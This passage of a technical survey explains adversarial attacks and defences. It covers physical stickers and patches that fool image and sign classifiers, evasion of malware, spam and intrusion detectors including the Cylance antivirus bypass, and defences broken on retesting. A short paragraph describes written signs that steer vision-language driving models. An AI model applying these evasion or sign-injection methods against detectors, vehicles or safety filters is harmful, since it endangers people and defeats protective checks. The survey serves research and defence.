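The attack that worked best on image files worked worst after the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps find subtler patterns, which the camera destroys more easily. High confidence on the file didn't help either. Among pictures where the classifier gave a wrong label a probability of at least 80%, printing and photographing undid 87.5% of the attacks aimed at the least likely label. The remaining attacks still caused a wrong answer, but not necessarily that label.

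In a separate test on 1,000 pictures, changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 20% of attacks of any type. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80% to 90% of the attacks made in repeated steps.

### Averaging over many views

Kurakin and colleagues did nothing to prepare their pictures for the camera. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built the camera into the attack with a method they called expectation over transformation. A transformation $t$ is anything that happens to the picture on its way to the classifier, such as rotation, rescaling, dimming or noise. The attacker chooses a range of transformations $T$ and looks for the altered picture $x'$ that does best on average across it:

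$$\max_{x'} \ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to } \ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\, t(x))\big] < \epsilon, \ \ x' \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $y_t$ is the target label, and $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ is the average over random draws of $t$. The function $d$ measures how different the altered and original pictures look after the transformation, because the classifier receives the transformed picture. In practice, Athalye and colleagues replaced the hard limit $\epsilon$ with a penalty on this difference.

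The attacker can't average over every possible view, so at each step they sample some views at random, compute the gradient for each and average the results. Averaging favours changes that help from most angles, because changes that help from only one tend to cancel out. For a solid object, $x$ is the colour pattern on the surface and $t$ draws the object from a random viewpoint. With the viewpoint and lighting fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so $t(x) = Mx + b$ and the gradient is easy to compute.

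Athalye and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 flat pictures with random target labels, using the weights of Inception v3. The classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of views, measured over 1,000 random views of each picture that included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way. They then computed surface patterns for ten simulated objects, with 20 random targets each. The classifier gave the target label in an average of 83.4% of views from all sides, though the rate was much lower for some combinations of object and target.

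Finally, they 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball in colour, adding camera noise and printing errors to the range of transformations. They took 100 photographs of each from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 and gave another wrong label in 16. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 and gave another wrong label in 31. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

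Two objects are a small sample, but the simulations suggest that the choice of target label wasn't the main obstacle. An attack that works across a wider range of transformations generally needs a larger and more visible change, and it isn't guaranteed to work for views outside the chosen range. Attackers have since used the same averaging against defences that alter each input at random.

### One sticker for any scene

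The turtle's pattern works only on that turtle. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, averaged over scenes as well as views to make a sticker that works wherever someone puts it. They looked for the patch $p$ that solves

$$\max_{p} \ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\ t \sim T,\ l \sim L}\big[\log P(y_t \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

where $A$ pastes the patch into picture $x$ at location $l$ after applying the transformation $t$. The patch can have any colours, so the attacker doesn't need to hide it. The limit is on how much of the picture it covers.

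Brown and colleagues computed a single patch for the label "toaster" using five ImageNet networks together, then printed it as a sticker. Without the sticker, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a table holding a banana and a notebook "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, pasted into other pictures at the same sizes, worked much less well, so the patch wasn't succeeding just because it looked like a toaster. They think it works because each picture gets only one label, which trains a network to detect the most prominent item and ignore the rest.

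An attacker could compute such a patch once and share it for others to print. The printed patch worked less well on Demitasse, an unfamiliar phone app, where it had an effect only if it filled a significant part of the picture. The instructions for readers who wanted to try it recommended keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright.

### Stop signs that read "Speed Limit 45"

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the idea to road signs. They took some of their views from real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, because simulated views can miss physical effects. Their search was for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

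$$\min_{\delta} \ \lambda \|M \cdot \delta\|_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)\Big]$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, so the background doesn't change. $T_i$ rotates and resizes the stickers to match the sign in photograph $x_i$, and $J$ is the loss for the target label $y^*$. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. To choose where the stickers go, the researchers first let the search alter the whole sign and noted where the changes were concentrated. They then shaped the mask to look like graffiti or abstract art.

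The researchers attacked two sign classifiers they had built, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, and the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. They had full access to all three. Each row of the table shows how often the classifier gave the target label for photos taken by a stationary camera at 10 to 15 combinations of distance and angle.

| Object and change | Target label | Classifier | Distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
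| Stop sign, full poster | Speed Limit 45 | LISA-CNN | 1.5–12 m | 100% |
| Stop sign, graffiti stickers | Speed Limit 45 | LISA-CNN | 1.5–12 m | 67% |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | Speed Limit 45 | LISA-CNN | 1.5–12 m | 100% |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | Speed Limit 80 | GTSRB-CNN | 1.5–12 m | 80% |
| Right-turn sign, altered arrow | Stop | LISA-CNN | 1.5–12 m | 73% |
| Microwave, one sticker | Phone | Inception v3 | 0.6–6 m | 90% |
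| Coffee mug, sticker | Cash machine | Inception v3 | 0.2–0.8 m | 71% |

The researchers also filmed the stop signs from a car, starting about 76 metres away and driving at up to 20 miles per hour. They classified every tenth frame. The abstract stickers produced the target label in 84.8% of these frames on LISA-CNN and 87.5% on GTSRB-CNN.

A person had cropped each picture to the sign before classification. When the researchers cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in the frame, the abstract stickers produced the target label about 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN.

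### From a cropped sign to a whole street

A car has to find a sign before it can read it. A detector does both by drawing boxes around objects in a scene and labeling each one. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos that Eykholt's team had published. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones.

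Lu and colleagues argue that close cropping hides most of the effects of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are less accurate, so the pattern's position varies from box to box. The sign classifiers also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, which may leave an attacker fewer pixels to change.

The experiment tested stickers on systems the stickers weren't designed for, so it couldn't show that detectors are safe. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fools a detector. Eykholt and colleagues soon did so by adapting their method to attack YOLO. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using printed speed-limit signs and no knowledge of the car's machine learning model.

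### Four cars on sale

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested how far such results extend. They studied four car models from four brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25-mile-per-hour signs, which made five pairs of car and sign.

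The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including one from Eykholt's group. They computed each attack on two substitute detectors and put the resulting stickers on signs on the roof of a parking structure. Each car approached from about 50 metres away at 5 miles per hour, three times for each combination.

Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, and the other 28 never worked. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and one used the attack from Eykholt's group. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested the attacks on academic models other than the ones used to compute them. An attack that had previously worked on an unnamed commercial car failed on all four cars.

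Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because they count all sales by five brands but tested only one model from each of four brands.

### Why a glimpse can be enough

Wang and colleagues attribute the low success rate to a feature they call spatial memorization. They showed a sign to each of four parked cars for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the cars still reacted as if the sign were there. A car with this feature needs to recognise a sign only once as it approaches, so an attack that hides the sign has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it.

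If there are $m$ such moments and the attack works at each independently with probability $q$, it hides the sign for the whole approach with probability $q^m$. An attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there needs to work only once, so it succeeds with probability $1 - (1-q)^m$. If $q$ is 50% and $m$ is 5, the hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and the false-sign attack about 97%. Wang and colleagues applied this logic to academic detectors and found that the attack from Eykholt's group, even with full access to the detector, hid a stop sign in 57% of frames but for a whole approach only 7% of the time.

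Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the only car without it resisted all six attacks and the car that failed had it. Poor transfer from the substitute detectors is a likely second cause. The slow test speed also favoured the cars with memory, because a car at 5 miles per hour has six times as long to recognise a sign as one at 30.

The study also doesn't show whether an attacker could choose what a car reads, because Wang and colleagues tested only attacks that hide a sign and left attacks that turn one sign into another for later work. Attacks that create a false sign involve a chosen label, and a car's memory should make them easier. One such attack scored 64% on academic detectors it wasn't computed on, compared with 12% for a hiding attack from the same earlier paper. Wang and colleagues didn't try the false-sign attack on the four cars.

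### Wrong distances and written commands

Two kinds of attack from 2026 affect vehicles without changing a classifier's label. In September, *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) attacked stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing the views from two lenses. If the focal length is 700 pixels and the lenses are 12 centimetres apart, a point 10 metres away shifts by 8.4 pixels between the two images. On a striped surface, many points look alike, so software may match the wrong pair. An error of 4 pixels would put the surface at about 19 metres or about 7 metres, depending on its direction.

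The researchers used simple repeating patterns to make obstacles seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer to the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera. The patterns also worked on a second commercial camera and on neural networks that estimate depth. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and part of it appeared close enough to cause an automatic response such as braking. Half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework.

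The attack changes the estimated distance to an obstacle but not the obstacle's label. It needs no machine learning, and Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, says such errors can also happen naturally.

The other attack puts written commands on signs for vision-language models to read. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) reports that a sign saying "Proceed" could direct a driving model through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. The word worked in yellow on a darker green but failed in black on neon green. MotorBox's *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un'auto a guida autonoma. Ecco come* gives success rates of 81.8% for driving and 95.5% for object tracking by drones. The researchers used simulations and a miniature car, so the results don't show that cars on sale are vulnerable.

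### How much control is left

Physical attacks can still produce a label chosen in advance. In experiments with printed objects and stickers, the target labels were "rifle", "espresso", "toaster", "phone", "cash machine" and three road signs. These successes mostly came at close range, against models whose weights the attacker had. The sign tests with a stationary camera used distances of up to 12 metres. The video tests began at 76 metres but used frames cropped by hand.

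There is less evidence on commercial products, and it mostly concerns other kinds of error. Stickers made one of four car models miss a stop sign at 5 miles per hour, and patterns made two stereo cameras measure distances incorrectly. These tests show that a determined attacker can sometimes disrupt such a product, but they don't establish that anyone can make a commercially sold car detect whichever sign they choose.

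## Malware, intrusion and spam detectors

An attacker can often change a great deal in malware, hostile network traffic or spam, as long as the program still runs, the traffic still connects and the message still persuades its reader. An altered photograph or road sign, by contrast, must still look right to a person. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) conclude in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that the size of a change hardly matters for malware. The attacker is limited instead to changes that leave the program working.

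Most of these detectors also have only two labels, so a targeted attack on them is no harder than an untargeted one.

### Good words and extra keywords

Evasion of this kind predates attacks on neural networks. As Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro recount in *More Is Never Less* (2026), Lowd and Meek showed more than twenty years ago that spammers could get past filters by adding a few words typical of legitimate email. The filters weighed the words in each message as evidence for or against spam, so the added words could outweigh the suspicious ones.

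Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that dates from 2013, turned the idea into a general method. They attacked detectors of malicious PDF files that counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's internal structure. If $x^0$ is the list of counts for a malicious file and $g$ is the detector's score, which is positive for "malicious", the attacker's problem is

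$$\text{minimise } g(x) \quad \text{subject to } \ d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max} \ \text{ and } \ x \ge x^0$$

The first condition limits the number of keywords the attacker may add. The second allows counts only to increase, because removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, whereas adding one is easy. The attack uses gradient descent to lower $g$, much as the image attacks do.

Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, and set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless ones. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear detector could almost always evade it with 5 to 10 additions. An attacker without the weights or the training data did nearly as well by training a substitute on only 100 files. The plain attack worked much less well on neural networks, largely because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary, which left the attack no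 slope to follow. Adding a term that pulled the counts towards those of known harmless files allowed the search to progress.

### From a list of features to a working file

The PDF experiment was unusual because the attacker could turn a change in the counts directly into a change in the file. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains why attackers can rarely do this. A detector first turns a real object $z$, such as a program, into a list of features $x = \varphi(z)$, and then classifies the list. The paper calls the set of possible lists the feature space and the set of real objects the problem space. An image classifier's features are the pixels, so an attacker who has the right list has the right picture. With software, an attacker may calculate a list of features that the detector would classify as benign,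 then find that no working program has those features.

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for an attack on real objects.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can make the change in practice | Adding to a program without deleting anything |
| Preserved semantics | The object still does its job | A program gives the same results in tests |
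| Plausibility | The object looks genuine to a person who inspects it | Code reads as if a programmer wrote it |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives any cleaning before classification | A filter that strips out redundant code leaves it alone |

Meeting these conditions brings in features the attacker didn't ask for. A new piece of code may need supporting code, which the detector sees as well. If $T$ is the change to the object and $\delta$ is the change the attacker wanted in the features, the result is

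$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $\eta$ stands for the side effects. They may push the score either way, and the attacker usually can't calculate them exactly in advance.

Under one theorem, an attack on the real object can exist only if an attack exists on the feature list, within the limits that the four conditions impose on the features. A second theorem gives the converse, and it also requires the attacker to know how to produce any permitted change of features in a real object. Image attackers who submit files can do this because they can set each pixel separately, but malware authors generally can't and have to search by trial.

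The search can still succeed. Pierazzi and colleagues tested it on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malware. They attacked DREBIN, a linear detector that records which components an app contains, such as permissions and web addresses. They also attacked a hardened version that spreads its weight over more features, so that an attacker has to change more of them. They had full knowledge of both detectors and only added material taken from harmless apps. They produced an evasive version of every detected malicious app on which their software ran without an error, most in less than 100 seconds.

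The 100% figure excludes apps on which the tool crashed, and the altered apps were tested only by installing and starting them on an emulator. Evading the hardened detector required more feature changes, but those changes added little to the effort of altering a real app, so counting them made the defence look stronger than it was.

### The antivirus that trusted a game

The commercial antivirus program CylancePROTECT, which relied mainly on a neural network to identify malicious files, failed in a similar way in July 2019. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber got it to pass malware that it had previously recognised. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), they bought a copy, studied how it scored files, and found that its makers had given certain legitimate programs special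 trust to prevent false alarms. Material from one of these programs, an online game, could outweigh everything else in a file when the network scored it.

The product gave each file a score from −1,000, the most malicious, to 1,000. WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, went from −1,000 to 545, and Mimikatz, a hacking tool, went from −799 to 998. In a wider test, about 84% of 384 malicious files passed. When the researchers ran altered files on a machine protected by the product, it didn't stop them. They used the same addition for every file, which made it the malware counterpart of a universal perturbation, except that it produced the label they wanted.

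BlackBerry (2019), which had acquired Cylance that year, denied that this was a universal bypass and described it as a technique that got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, conceded to Vice that the company might have "overestimated the goodness" of what the network had learned from good files. To fix the problem, BlackBerry added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

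The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notices about software flaws, covered the attack in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The notice gives Cylance's estimate of the success rate as 50%, against the researchers' figure of about 85%, and the center considered the effort needed low on either estimate. It expected the patch to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It inferred this from image classifiers, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files limits attackers more than the structure of images does.

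Two months later, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that the testing firm SE Labs, working at the company's request, had tried the original technique and some others on the new version, which caught every altered sample. This is good evidence that the patch stopped the published attack, but weaker evidence that it would stop new ones, because BlackBerry does not say how many files SE Labs used or whether the testers reverse-engineered the new model as Ashkenazy and Zini had the old one. Ashkenazy also pointed out that the bias towards games was there to prevent false alarms, so removing it risked bringing them back.

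### What an attacker on a network controls

Network intrusion detectors analyze summaries of connections, such as how many bytes each side sent and how long the exchange lasted. The attacker controls only one end of the connection. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) sorts the features in five public traffic datasets into three groups. The attacker sets some features directly, such as the bytes sent from the source, and can only influence others, such as connection rates over many exchanges. The rest, such as the size of a server's reply, depend on the other computer, the network or the monitoring system.

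Li's attacks changed only the features in the direct group. Li computed them on a local substitute model and never queried the targets. The targets were language models that read each connection as a short text description, and LightGBM, a conventional classifier built from decision trees. The success rates in the table are averages over five limits on how far each feature could change, from 1% to 50% of its normal range.

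| Traffic data | Direct control | Indirect influence | No control | Success, language models | Success, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD (1999) | 20 | 9 | 12 | 29% | 32% |
| UNSW-NB15 (2015) | 15 | 11 | 15 | 29% | 33% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 69% | 48% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 | 32 | 25 | 31% | 44% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 | 32 | 24 | 54% | 8% |

An attacker directly controls between 30% and 56% of the features, depending on the data. Li didn't test an attack that could change all of them, so the study can't show how much this restriction lowers the success rate. But the restriction alone is poor protection. On RT-IoT2022, the attacker controls a third of the features, and changes of just 1% of their range still fooled the language models 47% of the time.

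The share of features an attacker directly controls is also a poor predictor of how easily a classifier is fooled. The attacker controls about half the features in NSL-KDD and a third in RT-IoT2022, yet the language models were much easier to fool on RT-IoT2022. Neither kind of classifier was consistently safer. A conventional neural network resisted far better than both, with attacks succeeding 1% to 22% of the time. Li attributes this to attacks from the tree-based substitute transferring poorly to the network, rather than to the network being inherently robust.

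These numbers don't measure how many intrusions would go undetected. The classifiers have three to ten labels, and Li counts any wrong label as a success, including a harmless connection labelled as an attack. For hostile traffic alone, the average success rate against the language models was between 39% and 78%. Those successes include intrusions that the model mistakes for a different kind of attack, which would still raise an alarm.

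Li also didn't test whether the altered traffic would work. The study enforces only part of the first of Pierazzi and colleagues' four conditions. Some altered packet counts weren't whole numbers, and rounding them on NSL-KDD cut the success rate by about a quarter at budgets of 15% or more, but by only 4% at a budget of 5%. The results are best read as an estimate of how sensitive the classifiers are to the features an attacker controls.

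A defense that works for an older detector may not work for a language model that replaces it. Rounding the features coarsely before classification reduced the attack's success against LightGBM by 57% to 60% at a budget of 5%. The same step reduced success against a language model by 7% on RT-IoT2022 but increased it by 14% on HIKARI-2021.

### Larger language models

Language models also classify ordinary text, and they have become much larger. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether size makes such classifiers harder to fool. They trained models from two openly available families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, to separate spam from legitimate email, positive film reviews from negative ones, and to do several other two-label tasks. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights.

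A white-box attack then added ten tokens to the end of each text, leaving the original message in place. The researchers checked a random sample by hand to confirm that the correct label had not changed. A person reading the email might still find the ending odd, which would matter to a spammer.

Larger models were harder to fool on only some tasks. On film reviews, the attack succeeded on almost every text against the smallest Pythia model and on fewer than 20% against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. In a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones were somewhat harder to fool on film reviews but not on spam.

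The spam result is more troubling for defenders because they could not have predicted it from accuracy on unaltered emails. Pythia models at both ends of the range classified at least 98% of those emails correctly.

Training on attacked texts worked much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples but more computing to reach the same resistance. Models trained against tokens added at the end of a text did less well when the tokens came slightly earlier, though the large ones kept most of their resistance. No model reliably resisted tokens added at the beginning.

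Howe and colleagues also found that if the defender of a given model doubles the computing used for this training, the attacker can restore the old success rate by less than doubling the computing used for the attack. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that the defender could eventually gain the advantage. That is an extrapolation, since the attacker had the advantage at every size they tested. Filters that guard chatbots are also text classifiers, so a larger filter is not necessarily safer.

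### A score that can only rise

Nearly all the attacks on files and messages above worked by adding something, and a detector can be designed to be immune to that. For example, a hypothetical spam filter adds 3 points for "prize" and 2 for "urgent", subtracts 2 for "agenda", and blocks any message scoring 4 or more. A scam containing "prize" and "urgent" scores 5. If the scammer adds "agenda", the score falls to 3 and the message gets through. Without the negative weight, no added word can lower the score, so the scam stays blocked.

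A detector with this property is called monotone. If $S$ is the set of features in a file and $o$ is any set of features the attacker adds, its score $f$ satisfies

$$f(S \cup o) \ge f(S)$$

so a file that the detector flags stays flagged. The guarantee has no budget. It holds however much the attacker adds and even if the attacker knows every weight, whereas proven guarantees for image classifiers usually cover only changes up to a certain size.

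Gimenez and colleagues explain that this kind of guarantee requires both a monotone classifier and monotone features, meaning that no change available to the attacker can lower any feature's value. Counts usually meet this requirement, but proportions do not. If a byte value makes up 30 of the 100 bytes in a file, adding 200 other bytes leaves its count at 30 but cuts its proportion from 30% to 10%. Common feature sets for Windows malware include proportions, so a monotone classifier that uses them does not provide the guarantee.

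They also prove a converse, that any detector that resists a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitably processed features. The simplest construction uses the detector's own verdict as the only feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. If no available change turns a 1 into a 0, that feature can never decrease. Choosing a monotone design therefore does not, in principle, rule out any robust detector. The result does not help in finding a good one, because the construction starts from a detector that is already robust.

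### The price of ignoring good evidence

In the spam example, suppose a colleague sends an urgent email about the agenda for a staff party with a prize draw. The original filter gives it 3 points and delivers it. The monotone filter gives it 5 and blocks it, and raising the threshold enough to deliver it would also let the scam through. A monotone detector can't treat anything as evidence that an input is harmless, so it can't give games the special trust that Cylance did, and it loses the accuracy that such trust adds.

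Early monotone detectors caught much less malware as a result. Herzog and colleagues cite one, by Incer and colleagues, that lost about 13% of its detection rate. Carlini (2018), in *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses*, built a monotone network that judged programs by the files and system settings they accessed. It caught 33% of malware with false alarms on 1% of harmless programs. That is a poor result for an antivirus, but the ordinary network it replaced caught less than 10% after only three insertions of harmless activity.

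Herzog and colleagues, writing in November 2026, report that a different design removes most of the penalty. Their detector, MalSets, reads each feature of an Android app as a piece of text. A general-purpose language model turns the text into numbers, and a network $\phi$ turns those into a set of signals. For each signal $j$, the detector keeps only the highest value that any feature $s$ in the app produces, and then takes a weighted sum:

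$$r_j(S) = \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s), \qquad f(S) = \sum_j w_j\, r_j(S) + b, \quad w_j \ge 0$$

Adding features can raise a maximum but never lower it, and no weight is negative, so the total can't fall. The earlier approach of forcing every weight in a network to be non-negative restricts the whole model. In MalSets, $\phi$ can be any network, because it processes one feature at a time and its output for the malicious features doesn't depend on what else is in the app.

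Reading features as text also lets a detector use features that were absent from its training data. Most detectors keep a fixed list of features chosen at training time and ignore everything else. Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from Google Play, training on apps from 2021 and testing on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. In the test period, 85% of the distinct features had never appeared in the training year, so a detector with a fixed list would have ignored them.

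They compared MalSets with twelve other detectors under five kinds of attack, from random additions to a white-box attack designed for its structure. Each attack could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to an app. None evaded MalSets, as its mathematical guarantee implies. The accuracy results are more informative. They are measured by F1, a score that falls when a detector misses malware or raises false alarms. MalSets had the highest F1 under attack, and no other detector beat it both with and without attacks. The test used one collection of apps from one store, but it covered 30 months, a demanding period for a malware detector.

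The guarantee covers only additions to an app. Herzog and colleagues exclude removing or disguising parts of it, though they acknowledge that attackers can do both, and either could remove the feature that produced a high score. Gimenez and colleagues describe a partial remedy for one such case, in which an attacker swaps a system function for an equivalent. The count of one function falls as the count of the other rises, but a feature that counts both together stays the same. Their software learns these combinations from examples of past attacks, so it offers no guarantee against substitutions absent from those examples.

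The guarantee doesn't help against malware that a monotone detector misses even when unaltered. It also doesn't protect harmless programs, because additions can still raise a program's score until the detector calls it malicious.

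## Defences that failed when retested

Most defences for image classifiers have been supported by test results, rather than by a proof like the one that added material can't help an attacker against a monotone malware detector. Their inventors ran well-known attacks, found that most failed and reported high robust accuracy. Other researchers then attacked the same defences and measured much lower robust accuracy, usually with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence.

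### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues presented in 2016, changes the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities. It divides every score by a constant $T$, called the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The invented three-label classifier gives the grey cat picture scores of 3, 1 and 0, which become 84%, 11% and 4% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 100 they become 34%, 33% and 33%.

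Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same shape. The first learns from the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100. The second learns to reproduce the first network's probabilities at the same temperature. After training, the temperature goes back to 1. Learning from probabilities was meant to keep the second network from overfitting its training pictures and so remove the blind spots that attackers use.

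A network that must give confident answers after its scores are divided by a temperature of 100 learns scores about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute scores for a picture added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Once the temperature returns to 1, the scores are no longer divided. If the invented classifier's scores were 300, 100 and 0, the probability of "dog" would be about $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number the usual 32-bit format can hold is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores 0. The slopes of the probabilities also round to 0, and an attack that follows those slopes has no direction to move in.

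In the original tests of defensive distillation, the attack success rate fell from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method. The same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner modified a standard attack by shrinking the scores before the softmax and making two other small changes. The modified attack produced the label they had chosen on 96.4% of MNIST digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

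Their later attack avoids the rounding by using the gap between raw scores. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change their order, so "dog" would still overtake "cat" in the invented classifier at a budget just over 0.10, and an attacker could still use the raw scores to find which pixels to change. On distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the attack produced the chosen label every time, even when it was the hardest to reach. For random targets, distillation raised the average Euclidean change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 change is still less than 3 brightness steps per value.

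Carlini and Wagner also varied the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. An older attack failed more often as the temperature rose, but the size of the change their own attack needed stayed about the same, with a correlation of −0.05. Pictures altered to fool an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one if the ordinary network was confident enough in the wrong answer.

### Ten ways to spot an altered picture

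Other researchers tried to detect and reject altered pictures instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods from seven papers. They measured the average Euclidean change an attacker needed to make the classifier output a chosen label without triggering the detector, and set no fixed limit on the size of that change.

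Three of the methods train a neural network to recognise altered pictures. To attack a classifier and a separate detector together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one classifier with an extra label, "altered". If $Z_j$ are the classifier's scores and $D$ is the detector's score, which is positive for an altered picture, the extra label's score is

$$(D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_j Z_j(x)$$

If the highest ordinary score is 5, the extra label scores 6 and wins when $D$ is 0.2, but scores 4 and loses when $D$ is −0.2. An attack that makes the merged classifier choose "dog" therefore also fools the detector, so the attacker can use the same software as before.

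The table gives results on MNIST, where an unprotected network needed an average change of 2.05.

| Detector | Caught when the attacker ignored it | Change needed when the attacker targeted it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra label for altered pictures | 98.5% | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | 98% | 2.31 |
| Disagreement when parts of the network switch off at random | 75% | 3.68 |

The merged-classifier attack failed against the last method, dropout, which still caught 60% of the pictures. Carlini and Wagner then made the attack fool several randomly thinned copies of the network at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, dropout meant that attackers had to change pictures about five times as much, but people still couldn't see the changes. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten methods they hadn't completely broken. Five of the others gave no extra protection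 against an attacker who knew about them.

Some detectors had learned a quirk of the data. One relied on a statistical difference between natural and altered MNIST digits, which turned out to come from the border pixels. These are almost always exactly black in MNIST, and the attacks had been brightening them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Another detector measured how typical a picture's internal features were for its label, but 80% of altered CIFAR-10 pictures scored as more typical than the originals.

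Combining detectors didn't help much either. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), attacks designed to fool several detectors at once succeeded with only small changes to the pictures.

### When the slopes are hidden

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which the slopes no longer lead an attacker to nearby misclassified pictures, although those pictures still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described three ways a defence's design can cause this. A step such as rounding can make the slopes zero or wrong. Random changes to the input or the network can make them differ on every run. A long chain of calculations can make them almost zero or extremely large.

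They also listed signs that a published test has run into masking.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One large step works better than many small ones | The longer search is probably getting stuck |
| A black-box attack works better than a white-box one | Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker |
| An attack with no limit on changes sometimes fails | With no limit, the attacker can turn any picture into any other |
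| Random guessing finds errors that the gradient attack missed | The gradient is pointing the wrong way |
| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | Every change that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one |

These signs don't catch every case, but anyone can check for them without inventing a new attack.

### Stepping around a rounding step

Athalye and colleagues attack defences that contain a step with no useful slope. They keep the step when running the classifier forwards but replace it with a smoother function when computing the slopes backwards. They call this method backward pass differentiable approximation.

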